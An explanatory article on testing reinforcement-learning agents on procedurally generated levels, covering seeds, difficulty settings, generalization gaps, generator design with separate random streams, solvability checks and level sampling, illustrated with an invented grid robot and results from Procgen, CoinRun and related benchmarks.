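# Testing AI agents in procedurally generated environments with hidden seeds and difficulty levels

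## Why agents are tested on levels they have not seen

Procedural generation means using a program to create game levels, landscapes or problems instead of making them by hand. Game designers have used it since the late 1970s to give players a new maze or dungeon every time they play. Because a program can build any number of levels, artificial intelligence researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others to find out whether it has learned the task or only the levels it practised on.

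### Agents, seeds and levels

Most agents in this literature learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. At each step, the agent observes part of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It chooses actions using its policy, which is now nearly always a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting position to an ending, such as reaching the goal, dying or running out of time. The sum of the rewards in an episode is the return, which papers about games often call the score. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high returns more likely.

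In an invented example, a simulated robot must cross a walled grid to reach a charger. It gets a reward of 1 if it arrives before its battery runs out and 0 otherwise, so its average return is the share of grids it crosses in time. A program called the generator lays out each grid, which is called a level, from two inputs. The first is the seed, a number that starts the generator's random choices. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value, so the same seed always leads to the same choices. The second is a difficulty setting from 0 to 9, and higher settings add more walls. Seed 41 at setting 3 always produces the same grid, wall for wall. Seed 42 at setting 3 produces a different grid with about as many walls.

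Suppose the invented robot trains only on seed 41 at setting 3. Eventually it finds a route, say four squares right, two up and three right, and from then on it repeats the route and earns a return of 1 in every episode. It could be steering around walls that it sees, or repeating the same nine moves regardless of the walls. A single episode on seed 42 would probably distinguish these two policies. The robot's designers therefore train it on many seeds at settings 0 to 6 and hold out other seeds, and all of settings 7 to 9, for the test.

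### Competent on the first few levels

Real agents do fall into this trap. The clearest demonstration comes from Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games with generated levels that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A Procgen agent normally gets a freshly chosen level at the start of each episode. In one experiment, the researchers instead trained agents on levels in a fixed order. Every episode began on the same first level, an agent that completed a level moved on to the next, and any failure ended the episode. An episode could in principle go on forever, but agents rarely got past the twentieth level in any of the games.

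For the test, the researchers changed only the sequence of levels, which they drew at random, and scores fell sharply. In most of the games, the agents had become competent on the first several training levels, so the training curves looked good on their own. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the post that announced the suite, calls this an "illusion of meaningful progress". The researchers concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

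The scoring probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because one failure ends the episode and small differences in skill compound. An agent that clears 90% of levels completes nine on average before its first failure, while an agent that clears half of them completes one, so a less than twofold difference in success can produce a ninefold difference in return. But this affects only the size of the drop, since changing the order of the levels would not have lowered the score of an agent that had really learned to play.

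### From Atari to generated benchmarks

Cobbe and colleagues designed the fixed sequence to approximate how researchers had trained agents for years on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games that became the standard testbed after its release in 2013. The Atari console had no source of randomness. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that each game in the collection starts in the same state, and the same actions always lead to the same result. An agent can therefore get a high score by finding one good sequence of button presses and repeating it.

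Machado and colleagues ran an algorithm called the Brute to show how far playback could go. It keeps a tree of every history it has tried, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. On *Space Invaders* the Brute averaged 1,432 points, against 673 for DQN, the neural-network agent that had popularized Atari games in the field. It also beat DQN on *Asterix* but lost badly on three other games. The researchers then introduced sticky actions, which give the game a 0.25 probability at each step of repeating the previous action instead of executing the agent's new one. The Brute's *Space Invaders* score fell to 148, while DQN's stayed about the same at 687.

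This is good evidence that DQN was not replaying a fixed list of moves, but weaker evidence that it had learned to play *Space Invaders*, since the aliens still started in the same formation on the same screen. Cobbe and colleagues argue in the Procgen paper that sticky actions treat the problem superficially, because the agent still meets nearly identical states. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues had already found that agents memorised particular generated mazes, and that neither sticky actions nor random starting positions reliably stopped them.

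In most of machine learning, researchers routinely test a model on data kept apart from its training set. They report an image classifier's accuracy, for example, on images it was not trained on. In reinforcement learning, researchers usually reported results on the same task the agent had trained on. Around 2018, several groups set out to change this. One benchmark divided the levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* into training and test sets, but a commercial game has a limited number of levels, and agents struggled to learn anything general from so few.

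A generator removes the shortage of levels. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) wrote generators for four arcade-style games and compared agents trained on generated levels with agents trained on hand-drawn ones. In a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, agents trained for 60 million steps on a single hand-drawn level averaged 6.97 out of a possible 8 points on that level, but they did worse than a player pressing buttons at random on three of the other four hand-drawn levels.

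Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which the character runs from left to right towards a coin, at the end of 2018 in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They kept it simple so that existing algorithms could nearly master every level, given enough levels and time. A failure on new levels would then be hard to attribute to the game itself. Each level is determined by its seed, and there are 2³² seeds, about four billion, so the supply of test levels is practically unlimited. The agents still overfitted, doing better on their training levels than on new ones, even when trained on thousands of levels. Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional generated game, followed in 2019, and CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in Procgen. In 2020 another group turned *NetHack*, an old game that generates a new dungeon for each player, into an environment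 for learning agents.

Researchers still use this design, and they now also apply it to agents that never trained on games. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) offers 37 generated tasks, each at four difficulty levels, with separate pools of seeds for training and evaluation. Agents that learn from scratch play the same evaluation levels as language models, which receive the grid as text.

### Contexts

These benchmarks look very different on screen, so it helps to have one description that fits them all. The usual one comes from *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which builds on earlier formalisms, notably one by Hallak and colleagues (2015).

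The starting point is the standard mathematical model of a task in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. It consists of

- a set of states S and a set of actions A,
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′,
- a reward function r, and
- a distribution p(s₀) over starting states.

A contextual Markov decision process extends an ordinary one with a set of contexts C and a probability p(c) for each context c. At the start of each episode, a context is sampled according to p(c) and stays fixed until the episode ends. Everything except the set of actions may depend on the context, including where the agent starts, what its actions do, what it sees, and what earns a reward. Each context therefore defines an ordinary Markov decision process, which is one level.

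For the invented robot, c is the pair (seed, difficulty setting), so (41, 3) is one context and (42, 3) is another. In Procgen, c is the seed, and each of the 16 games is a separate contextual process. The agent normally does not see c. If the robot could read "41" off the screen, it could look up the route for grid 41 without looking at the walls. *DiscoGen* (2026), a paper about generating machine learning research tasks, still uses this formalism to define procedural generation, with a few configuration variables as c.

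Training and testing now come down to a choice of two sets of contexts, C_train and C_test, both taken from C. Write R(π, c) for the average return of a policy π on the level that c fixes. The average return over a set of contexts C′ is then

R(π, C′) = Σ p′(c) · R(π, c), summed over the contexts c in C′,

where p′(c) is p(c) rescaled so that the probabilities within C′ add up to 1. The agent may practise only on contexts in C_train. Its result is R(π, C_test), measured with no further learning, and this is what "zero-shot" means in the title of the survey. A hidden seed, in these terms, is a context that belongs to C_test and not to C_train.

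### The generalization gap and its weakness

The obvious thing to compute next is how much worse the agent does on the test contexts than on the training contexts. Kirk and colleagues define the generalization gap as

GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test).

If the hypothetical robot crosses 95% of its training grids and 60% of the test grids, its gap is 35 percentage points. A large positive gap indicates that an agent has learned its training levels too specifically.

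A small gap between training and test returns is harder to interpret, because even a policy that has learned nothing can have one. If the training and test levels come from the same source, a policy that chooses every action at random has the same expected return on both. Its expected gap is zero, which would count as perfect generalization if the gap were the only measure.

In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) quantified this by comparing a random policy with agents trained on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games. Both were run on the training levels and on held-out levels. Three of the games are enough to show the range.

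| Game | Policy | Return, training levels | Return, held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | random | 1.24 | 1.17 | 0.07 |
| Miner | trained | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.55 |
| CoinRun | random | 2.94 | 3.28 | −0.34 |
| CoinRun | trained | 5.74 | 5.72 | 0.02 |
| Heist | random | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |
| Heist | trained | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |

A smaller gap does not necessarily mean a better agent. In Miner the random policy has by far the smaller gap, but the trained agents collect five times its return on levels that neither has seen. The trained CoinRun agents also have almost no gap, but their skill is modest, since they score under 6 in a game where the coin is worth 10. The Heist agents trained about three times as long as the others and learned a good deal about their 200 levels, yet on new levels Keshari could not distinguish their performance from chance. The random policy's own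 gaps differ slightly from zero because some samples of levels are easier than others. These results come from one preprint, and most of its agents had short training runs by Procgen's standards, but Cobbe and colleagues had also found in the original Procgen results that some games showed a small gap only because the agents played badly on both training and new levels.

Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting test return as the main measure and the gap between training and test return as a secondary one. I think there is a reasonable case for reporting the gap, but no serious case for reporting it alone. Benchmark games are very different from any job an agent might eventually do, so a user who wants to avoid unpleasant surprises may prefer an algorithm whose training performance reliably predicts its later performance, even if its average score is somewhat lower.

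### New levels from the same source, or from another

The argument about the random policy assumed that training and test levels come from the same source. If they don't, a gap may not be a sign of overfitting. Suppose the robot in the example moves at random and reaches the charger on 30% of training grids, at settings 0 to 6, but on only 5% of test grids, at settings 7 to 9, which have more walls. This 25-point gap comes from the harder test grids. The robot can't have overfitted, because it hasn't learned anything.

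There are two kinds of test, and they measure different things. In a same-distribution test, the training and test levels are drawn at random from the same range of levels, with the same probabilities. Procgen works this way, and so would a test of the robot on hidden seeds at settings 0 to 6. As in an opinion poll, if the sample of test levels is large and the agent has not seen them, its average return on the sample is a fair estimate of its average over all the levels the generator produces at those settings.

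In a different-distribution test, the test levels come from a source not used in training, such as settings 7 to 9 or a human designer. Sampling arguments therefore cannot show that skill will carry over to them. Whether it does depends on what the old and new levels have in common, and Kirk and colleagues note that it is easy to construct cases where skill could not carry over at all without prior knowledge of the new levels.

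Experiments by Justesen and colleagues show that an agent's success on new generated levels can reveal little about how it will do on levels designed by hand. In *Frogs*, a road-crossing game, their best agents won 57% of new generated levels at the top difficulty setting. In *Solarfox*, a game about collecting gems, an agent earned about 63% of the maximum score on new generated levels, also at the top setting. The researchers then tested the agents on five handmade levels for each game. The *Frogs* agents won none of them, while the *Solarfox* agent, which came from a single training run, earned between 45% and 76% of the maximum score.

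## Building a generator with seeds and a difficulty setting

Whoever writes the generator decides most of what new levels share with the training levels. The first requirement is that the same seed must always produce the same level.

### One seed, one level

A calculation turns the seed into a sequence of numbers, which the level generator uses in order. The first might set where the robot starts, the second where the first wall goes, and so on. *What is seeding?*, a post by a developer of the dungeon game Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup, compares the sequence to a code book. Two computers decode the same level only if they start at the same place in the book and use each number for the same decision. If one computer takes an extra number, every later decision can change, and the levels soon have little in common.

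The game's developers had to add seeds to a program that wasn't designed to use them. Before version 0.23, the game used one random sequence for both events during play and building levels, and it built each level only when the player entered it. One extra sword stroke on level 2 could therefore change all of level 3.

A separate random sequence for each level does not fully solve this problem. The game has a monster called Sigmund who can appear only once. Suppose the sequences for levels 3 and 4 would both produce him. A player who takes the stairs meets him on level 3, while a player who falls down a shaft meets him on level 4. The generator then has to replace him on the other level, which changes how the rest of that level is generated. The developers fixed this by building the whole dungeon before play starts. An environment for learning agents needs the same rule, because otherwise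 two agents that behave differently can face different levels under the same seed.

Most of the remaining trouble came from seeds that produced different dungeons on different computers. Some of the causes look harmless. Operating systems can list the files in a folder in different orders, so "item 3" is not always the same item. C++ does not fix the order of function calls within a calculation, so a line that subtracts one die roll from another may compute 3 − 5 with one compiler and 5 − 3 with another. Sorting routines differ in how they order tied items, and processors differ in the last digits they compute for fractions, which can change whether a number rounds up or down.

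To catch such faults, the developer wrote a script that generates a dungeon twice from the same seed and compares the lists of prefabricated areas. According to Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup, true failures on a single device were fairly rare. A research group that trains on one kind of machine and tests on another should therefore run the comparison across both.

### Separate streams for layout, appearance and events

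If wall positions and wall colours come from the same sequence of random numbers, a programmer who adds a colour may move the walls by accident. Programmers usually prevent this by giving each job its own sequence, or stream. A sensible division has one stream for the layout, one for the appearance and one for events during the episode, such as enemy movements. Testers can then show an agent a familiar layout in unfamiliar colours.

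All the streams have to follow from one seed, but adding small numbers to that seed is the wrong way to derive them. If the layout stream for the invented robot's grids starts from the seed itself and the appearance stream from the seed plus 1, the numbers that colour grid 41 will also place the walls of grid 42. *Parallel random number generation*, part of the documentation for the Python numerical library NumPy, marks this kind of addition as unsafe because people often choose seeds that are only one or two apart. The mistake can also spoil a test that relies on hidden seeds. If each training computer adds its own number to the seed, computer 1 working on seed 41 builds the level that the testers have held back as seed 42.

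The safe method is to pass the stream number and the seed to NumPy as a list, such as [2, 41], which NumPy scrambles into a starting value for the random sequence. Changing one bit of the input changes each bit of the output with a probability of about one half, so neighbouring seeds give unrelated sequences. This matters for Procgen, where a training set is a run of consecutive seeds. Careless seeding of one popular algorithm gives very similar sequences for seeds 12345 and 12346. NumPy's documentation gives the chance that any two of n streams coincide as about n² × 2⁻¹²⁸, or roughly 2⁻⁸⁸ for a million streams.

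Designers can also choose whether events during an episode depend on the level seed. In Procgen's *Chaser*, a maze game inspired by *Ms. Pac-Man*, the enemies' moves look random but follow from the level seed. Cobbe and colleagues made all 16 games deterministic, so the same actions on the same level always produce the same result. This makes a strange episode easy to replay and investigate, but an agent that trains on few levels can memorize the enemies' movements as well as the walls. Designers can instead give each episode a second seed. Repeated attempts at one level then differ, so a tester can tell a hard level from bad luck, and can still replay any episode if both seeds were recorded.

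### Pinning the version

A seed identifies a level only when paired with a specific version of the generator's code. Adding one random draw near the start of the layout code can change the level that every seed produces, without causing an error or visibly changing the kind of level generated. Scores from before and after the change then come from different tests.

The code a generator depends on can change too. NumPy's *Compatibility policy* guarantees the same numbers from the same seed only if the program makes the same calls in the same order, with the same build of NumPy, in the same environment and on the same machine. Feature releases may change the numbers. Even on one machine, requesting one number five times may give different results from requesting five numbers at once.

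Researchers therefore pin the version, meaning they fix the exact release of the generator and report it with their results. OpenAI recommends this in Procgen's documentation, and has left known bugs in four of the games unfixed so that others can still reproduce published results. The same release can still produce different levels on different machines, so testers should also save the finished test levels, or at least a checksum of each. A small grid takes up a few dozen characters, so even a large test set takes little storage.

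### Steps, grammars and templates

The simplest way to turn random numbers into a level is a fixed series of steps, which game developers call constructive generation. Justesen and colleagues wrote their four generators this way after analysing the main components of the handmade levels. A level in their framework is a grid of characters, each of which represents an object. The Zelda generator works as follows:

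1. Carve a maze with Prim's algorithm.
2. Remove some of the walls at random places.
3. Put the player on a random empty tile.
4. Put the key and the exit door at random places far from the player.
5. Put enemies in the maze, also far from the player.

Prim's algorithm starts with one open cell and repeatedly opens a passage from the open region to a random neighbouring closed cell. Each new cell joins a region that is already connected, so the finished maze has exactly one route between any two cells. Removing walls in the second step only adds routes. The player can always walk to the key and then to the door, so the generator doesn't need to check afterwards that the level is solvable. Keeping the door at a distance also prevents levels that end after a few steps.

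The generator for Boulderdash, a game about digging for gems under falling rocks, starts with a cave instead of a maze. It makes the cave with a cellular automaton, a grid in which every cell repeatedly changes according to its neighbours. In a typical version, each cell starts as rock or empty space at random and becomes rock if most of the cells around it are rock. After a few rounds, the random pattern turns into caverns. The generator then adds the player, a door, at least ten gems and some enemies at random locations.

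Caves look more natural than mazes, but a cellular automaton alone does not guarantee that they connect. Cobbe and colleagues therefore start the automaton from a maze-like pattern in *Jumper*, a Procgen game in which a rabbit looks for a carrot. They also roughen long vertical walls to create ledges, which the rabbit can use to climb out of places where it would otherwise be stuck.

Scattering objects works less well when a level has locks, because a key can land behind its own door and make the level impossible. Each further lock adds to the risk. To address this, *Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) generates a plan of the action before any geometry. In the game, the character climbs a tower of up to 100 floors. The plan for each floor is a graph whose nodes are rooms with a purpose, such as a key room, a puzzle room or the exit.

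The graph begins as two connected nodes, the start and the exit. The program then applies a graph grammar, a set of rules that each replace a small pattern of nodes with another. A rule might put a locked door between two rooms and attach a room with the key on the near side. Each node has an access level, the number of locked doors the player must open to enter that room. A "recipe" fixes the order of the rules and lets the program repeat some a random number of times. Recipes for higher floors produce more complicated plans.

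A second, simpler grammar turns the graph into a grid of rooms. The program then fills each room using a template for its type. Each template is a grid of 3×3, 4×4 or 5×5 positions, and each position specifies either a particular object or a category from which the program picks at random. A limited number of templates therefore produces a much larger number of rooms, though all of them follow patterns that a person drew.

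### Making sure levels can be solved

An agent learns nothing from an impossible level, which also unfairly lowers its test score. The Zelda maze is built in a way that avoids this. When that isn't possible, the generator can often create the solution first and then build the problem around it. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for many of its 400 environments, each of which generates one type of problem for language models and checks the answers.

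In one of these, the model must find a Hamiltonian path, a route through a network that follows its arrows and visits every point exactly once. Nobody knows a method that finds such paths quickly in all large networks, so the generator builds the path first. It shuffles the points, draws an arrow from each to the next, and then adds random arrows to hide the path. To check an answer, the program only has to verify that the arrows exist and that every point appears once. For the integration problems, the program similarly makes up a function, differentiates it and asks the model to integrate the result. It starts with the answer because a randomly chosen function might have no integral in terms of ordinary functions.

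Planting solutions restricts which problems can occur. The Sudoku environment starts with one standard solved grid, swaps rows and columns and relabels digits in ways that keep it valid, and then blanks out some cells. Every puzzle's solution is therefore a rearrangement of the same grid, and many valid Sudoku grids can't be produced this way. This restriction will hardly affect a model's performance, but a designer who plants solutions should check what else they have in common.

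Another option is to generate levels without guaranteeing that they can be solved, then run a solver, a program that looks for a solution, and discard any level that has none. For a walled grid, breadth-first search is enough. It spreads outward from the start one move at a time until it reaches the goal or runs out of squares. However, discarding levels can distort the difficulty setting. If 1% of grids with few walls and 60% of grids with many are discarded, the crowded grids that remain will tend to be those with convenient gaps, so they will be easier than their number of walls suggests.

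The third possibility is to accept a few bad levels. Cobbe and colleagues tried to make every Procgen level solvable but did not strictly guarantee it, and they believed that more than 99% were solvable in each game. That estimate was too high for *Jumper*. According to OpenAI's documentation, a bug places the player on top of an obstacle or the goal in about 7% of its levels. The episode then ends after one action, nearly always with no reward, so even a perfect player would average only a little over 9.3 of the 10 available points. The bug affects all agents alike, so it should not change their ranking much on a large sample, but anyone who assumes a perfect player would average 10 will underrate every *Jumper* agent.

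### What the difficulty setting should change

Justesen and colleagues set each level's difficulty with a number from 0 to 1. As it rises, the level contains more enemies or more things to collect, the layout becomes harder to navigate, and in two of the four games the area open to the player grows. A single number is convenient, but if an agent fails at 0.9, the experimenter can't tell whether the enemies or the layout caused the failure. To find out, a designer can give the generator a separate input for each and let the overall setting raise them together.

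The difficulty setting also affects how many different levels exist. The researchers estimate that each game has about 10⁸ possible levels at low difficulty and 10²⁴ at high difficulty. A 32-bit number allows about four billion seeds, which is more than 10⁸, so some seeds must produce identical levels at low difficulty. An agent tested on a new seed may therefore get a level it has already seen.

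Procgen's two settings, "easy" and "hard", each describe a whole distribution of levels rather than the difficulty of a single level. Cobbe and colleagues note that difficulty varies widely within both. In *Maze*, for example, the documented sizes run from 3×3 to 25×25, each equally likely, so the same setting can produce a nearly trivial maze or a large labyrinth. The labels are mainly useful for planning experiments, because training on "easy" takes about an eighth of the computing power. They are less useful for holding out difficult levels, because an agent that trains on "easy" and scores well on "hard" may have earned much of its score on levels like those it practised on.

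Zeng and colleagues have a stricter rule for single problems. A harder problem should contain the easier ones, so that anyone who can solve every problem at one setting can also solve every problem below it. For example, a method for sorting four numbers can also sort 5, 3 and 8, because you can add a smaller number such as 1, sort all four, and remove the 1. This works for a list of any length, so length is a sound measure of difficulty. For integrals, a method that can integrate f + 1 can also integrate f, and the setting controls the size of the formula.

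This rule fixes the order of the settings but not the distance between them. In the sorting environment, the list has roughly 3 × 1.1ᵈ numbers at setting d, or about 3 at setting 0, 8 at setting 10 and 20 at setting 20. The Hamiltonian path environment starts with 3 points and adds one per setting. The Sudoku environment allows grids of up to 4×4 at setting 0 and up to 9×9 at setting 1. Setting 10 therefore means something different in each environment, so an average across environments at that setting has no clear interpretation.

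A harder level can also contain all the easier ones and still require something new. In Obstacle Tower, locked doors first appear on floor 5, so moving up from floor 4 adds a new kind of task as well as more of the old ones. The rule also applies to problems and may not hold for what a neural network learns from them. A person who can sort four numbers will think of adding a 1 to sort three, but an agent may not. At one stage of training, Justesen's agents that practised only on the hardest Zelda levels did worse than random play on medium ones.

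### The generator for the invented robot

The invented robot's world has 8 columns and 8 rows, and the robot moves up, down, left or right. It starts somewhere in the left-hand column, and the charger stands somewhere along the far right wall. The whole generator fits into a few lines of pseudocode:

```
VERSION = 1.0

make_level(seed, difficulty):            # difficulty runs from 0 to 9
    layout = new_stream([1, seed])
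    looks  = new_stream([2, seed])

    start   = (column 0, layout.random_row())
    charger = (column 7, layout.random_row())

    squares = layout.shuffle(all squares except start and charger)
    walls   = empty set
    for square in the first 4 × (difficulty + 1) squares:
        if route_exists(start, charger, walls + square):
            add square to walls

    colours = looks.random_palette()
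    return start, charger, walls, colours, battery = 100 moves
```

The function `route_exists` is the breadth-first search described above. It runs before the program places each wall, and the program skips any wall that would cut the robot off. Every grid is therefore solvable, and the program never has to discard a whole grid. Because some walls are skipped, the number of walls can vary slightly between grids at the same setting. The battery is always sufficient too, since the shortest route enters each of the 64 squares at most once.

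The difficulty setting does not go into either stream, so the order of the shuffled squares depends only on the seed. At setting 3 the program tries the first 16 squares in the list, and at setting 4 it tries the same 16 and then four more. Grid (41, 4) therefore contains all the walls of grid (41, 3). Any route across the harder grid also works on the easier one, which is the containment that Zeng and colleagues ask for. If the designers had started the layout stream from [1, seed, difficulty], the two grids would have been unrelated. Because the grids overlap, testers at settings 7 to 9 must use new seeds, or the robot will meet its old training grids with a few walls added.

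Even setting 0 has four walls, which allow about 36 million layouts. Without walls, only the starting row and the charger row would vary, giving 8 × 8 = 64 layouts. The robot would meet all of them early in training, and hidden seeds at setting 0 would produce nothing new except the colours.

The grids have no random events so far. If the designers later want the robot's wheels to slip sometimes, they can add a third stream, [3, seed, attempt], without changing any existing grid.

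### Checking that the order is right

Containment guarantees that the shortest route across a given seed's grid never gets shorter as the setting rises, but the route may stay the same length. Four extra walls may all land in a corner that the robot has no reason to visit, so some grids at setting 7 will be no harder than others at setting 4. The designers could measure this by generating a thousand grids at each setting, computing each grid's shortest route with the solver they already have, and comparing the averages and the spread. If the averages barely rise from 6 to 7, holding out setting 7 does little to test the robot on harder grids.

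A solver measures only what it was written to compute. Breadth-first search finds the shortest route through a winding grid as reliably as through an open one, but a person or a neural network may find the winding grid much harder to follow. Results from players can show such differences. Juliani and colleagues asked 15 employees of Unity, the company behind Obstacle Tower, to play an early version with 25 floors. After five minutes of practice, they cleared an average of 15.6 floors on towers they had not seen. Of two standard learning algorithms trained on 100 towers, the better one averaged 3.4 floors on new towers, and neither learned to deal with the locked doors on floor 5. Volunteers from one company are only a rough guide to human ability, but the difference is too large for that to matter. Floors that get gradually harder for people can therefore include one that an agent is almost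 unable to pass.

If the difficulty setting is meant for agents, the most direct way to check it is to test reference agents, which are agents of known ability. The simplest one presses buttons at random. In Justesen's results, it scored lower at difficulty 1 than at 0.5 in Zelda, Solarfox and Boulderdash, and in Frogs it almost never won at either setting. A trained agent gives more information, but its results depend on what it trained on. If the invented robot has practised on settings 0 to 6 and does badly at 7, the cause may be difficulty or unfamiliarity. The designers should train a separate reference robot on all ten settings in equal proportions and look at its success rate at each one. If it still does worse as the setting rises, unfamiliarity can't explain the drop.

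## Training on an unlimited supply of levels

With a level generator, designers can train an agent on a hundred levels or a hundred million. Using more levels makes memorizing them less useful, but it also gives the agent less practice on each one. The benefit of adding levels therefore shrinks, sooner in some games than in others.

### How many levels an agent needs

To measure this in CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents that differed only in the number of levels available to them. Eight had fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new random seed in every episode. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, and the ninth saw about 2 million levels in that time. At the same pace, an agent with 100 levels would play each one about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels would play each one about 125 times.

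The researchers ran the experiment with two neural networks, a small one from early work on Atari games and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. They repeated everything five times with new training sets. The table gives the percentage of levels completed.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
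| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| New level every episode | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Increasing the training set from 100 levels to 4,000 raised the deeper network's score on new levels by 29 points, while going from 16,000 to an unlimited supply added half a point. The small network still gained 2.5 points from going from 16,000 to an unlimited supply. The two networks did equally badly on new levels after training on only 100, so the extra depth did not make up for a very small training set. But the deeper network needed far fewer levels to reach a given score. After training on 2,000 levels, it completed 90.9% of new ones, slightly more than the small network did with an unlimited supply.

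Cobbe and colleagues later ran a larger version on all 16 Procgen games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and 200 million steps per agent. Agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game and needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. A training run takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so the researchers recommend a standard training set of 500 levels for routine comparisons. They chose 500 because it is near the point where agents begin to do well on new levels.

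The figure of 10,000 does not hold for every game. In a maze game that the researchers tested alongside CoinRun, the agent sees only a nine-by-nine patch around itself and has to remember where it has been. Agents trained on 16,000 of these mazes solved 99% of them but only 87% of new ones. The gap closed somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 training mazes.

More levels can also keep raising scores after the gap has closed. CoinRun-Platforms is a harder variant of CoinRun with larger levels and several coins to find. Agents trained on 6,400 levels averaged 11.7 points on those levels and 11.4 on new ones, while agents with an unlimited supply averaged 16.0 and 15.9. Stopping at 6,400 levels because the gap was small would have left scores more than a quarter lower.

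### Why training scores can rise with more levels

In CoinRun-Platforms, training scores first fell and then rose as the number of training levels grew. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 on those levels, mostly by memorizing them, since they averaged only 2.2 on new ones. The training score fell to 10.4 with 1,600 levels, then rose to 16.0 as more were added. The same late rise occurred in many Procgen games. This is surprising because an image classifier usually fits its training set less well as the set grows.

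Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. Generated levels vary in difficulty, so a large set contains many easy ones, and the agent can use what it learns on those in harder levels. The invented robot might reach the charger by chance in a nearly empty grid after a few dozen random moves, but almost never in a crowded grid at setting 6. If it has learned to head for the charger in the nearly empty grids, it can start from that behavior in the crowded ones.

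The Procgen researchers tested training without easy levels by picking one hard level in each of eight games and training an agent only on that level. After 200 million steps, the agents averaged zero in all eight games because they never found a reward to learn from. This supports the explanation, but the experiment changes both the number of levels and their difficulty, so it can't show how much of the rise comes from the easy levels.

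### How much of the supply an agent meets

The supply of levels depends on how many seeds the generator accepts and how many distinct levels it can build from them, and the agent trains only on the levels it has time to play. Writers often call this supply unlimited. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026), for example, says procedural generators provide "unlimited problem instances".

Suppose a generator has N equally likely levels and the agent plays n episodes, each with a random seed. The expected share of levels that it meets at least once is

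1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−n/N).

The table applies this to a generator with a different level for each of 2³² seeds and to one with only 10⁸ distinct levels, which is the estimate for Justesen's games at low difficulty.

| Training episodes | Share met, 2³² levels | Share met, 10⁸ levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.02% | 1% |
| 100 million | 2.3% | 63% |
| 1 billion | 21% | over 99.9% |

The same percentage is the chance that the agent has already played a randomly drawn test level. After a million episodes, this chance is too small to matter much for either generator. After 100 million, most test levels from the smaller generator would be repeats, even if the testers had kept their seeds secret. CoinRun's ninth agent had trained on about 0.05% of the possible seeds, so about five of 10,000 random test episodes would repeat a training level if the testers took no precautions.

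The calculation is too optimistic when some levels are more common than others, because the agent soon encounters the common ones. Each difficulty setting also needs its own N. The invented robot has about 36 million layouts at setting 0, and a million episodes there would cover about 3% of them. In RLVE's Hamiltonian path environment, the networks at setting 0 have three points and six possible arrows, which allows fewer than 2⁶ = 64 networks. A language model could encounter nearly all of them within a few hundred problems. The supply of problems in that environment is unlimited only because the difficulty can keep rising.

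### Choosing which level comes next

Because the agent plays so few of the possible levels, it matters which ones it plays. In the experiments so far, the researchers used uniform sampling, which gives every training level the same chance of being picked in every episode. This is simple but wastes practice, because a robot that already crosses nearly every grid at setting 0 would still spend a seventh of its episodes there.

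*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) proposed returning to the levels from which the agent still has most to learn. The method requires only that the program can reload a level from its seed, and it doesn't use a difficulty setting.

To estimate how much a level can still teach, the method uses a prediction that many agents make anyway. Alongside its policy, such an agent learns a value function V(s), which predicts the return still to come from state s. Its error at step t is

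δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where rₜ is the reward and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The level's score is the average size of the accumulated errors over the T steps of the latest episode:

S = (1/T) Σₜ | Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ |, with k running from t to the end of the episode.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the later errors count. The errors are small on levels the agent always completes, because it learns to predict success, and on levels far beyond its ability, where it correctly predicts failure. They are largest on levels it sometimes completes, and the method replays these most.

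Each training episode then goes as follows:

1. The program decides whether to play a new level or replay an old one. With a fixed training set, the chance of a replay equals the share of the set that the agent has already seen.
2. For a replay, the program ranks the old levels by score and gives each one a probability proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β). In the main Procgen experiments β was 0.1, so the second-ranked level had only 1/1,024 of the first one's chance.
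3. In about 10% of replays, the program ignores the scores and favours levels that the agent has not played for a long time, because their scores are out of date.
4. After the episode, the program gives the level a new score, so another level can take first place.

On the easy setting of Procgen, with 200 training levels per game, the method raised the average test return by 28% over uniform sampling. The gains were statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. Much of the average gain comes from *BigFish*, where the score rose from 3.7 to 10.9. The average gain across the other 15 games was about 17%, with no gain in *Maze*.

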